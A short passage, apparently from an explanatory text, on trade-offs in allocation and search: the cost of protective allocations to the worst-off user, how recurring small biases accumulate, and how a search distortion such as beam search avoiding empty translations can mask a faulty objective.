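Protection also lowers the score on the original objective. In the network example, the allocation that reaches 75% on every measure gives the worst-off user 0.75 units instead of 1. An operator who cares only about the worst-off user should choose the allocation 1, 1, 4.

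How often a decision recurs also matters. An error that favours A one week and B the next largely cancels out over a year, while a smaller one that always favours A keeps adding up. A correction that takes an engineer a day may be too much work for a single decision but worthwhile for one that a program makes every five minutes.

Some distortions are useful because they offset a fault in the objective, as when beam search avoided empty translations. In such cases, developers should correct the objective before they improve the search.
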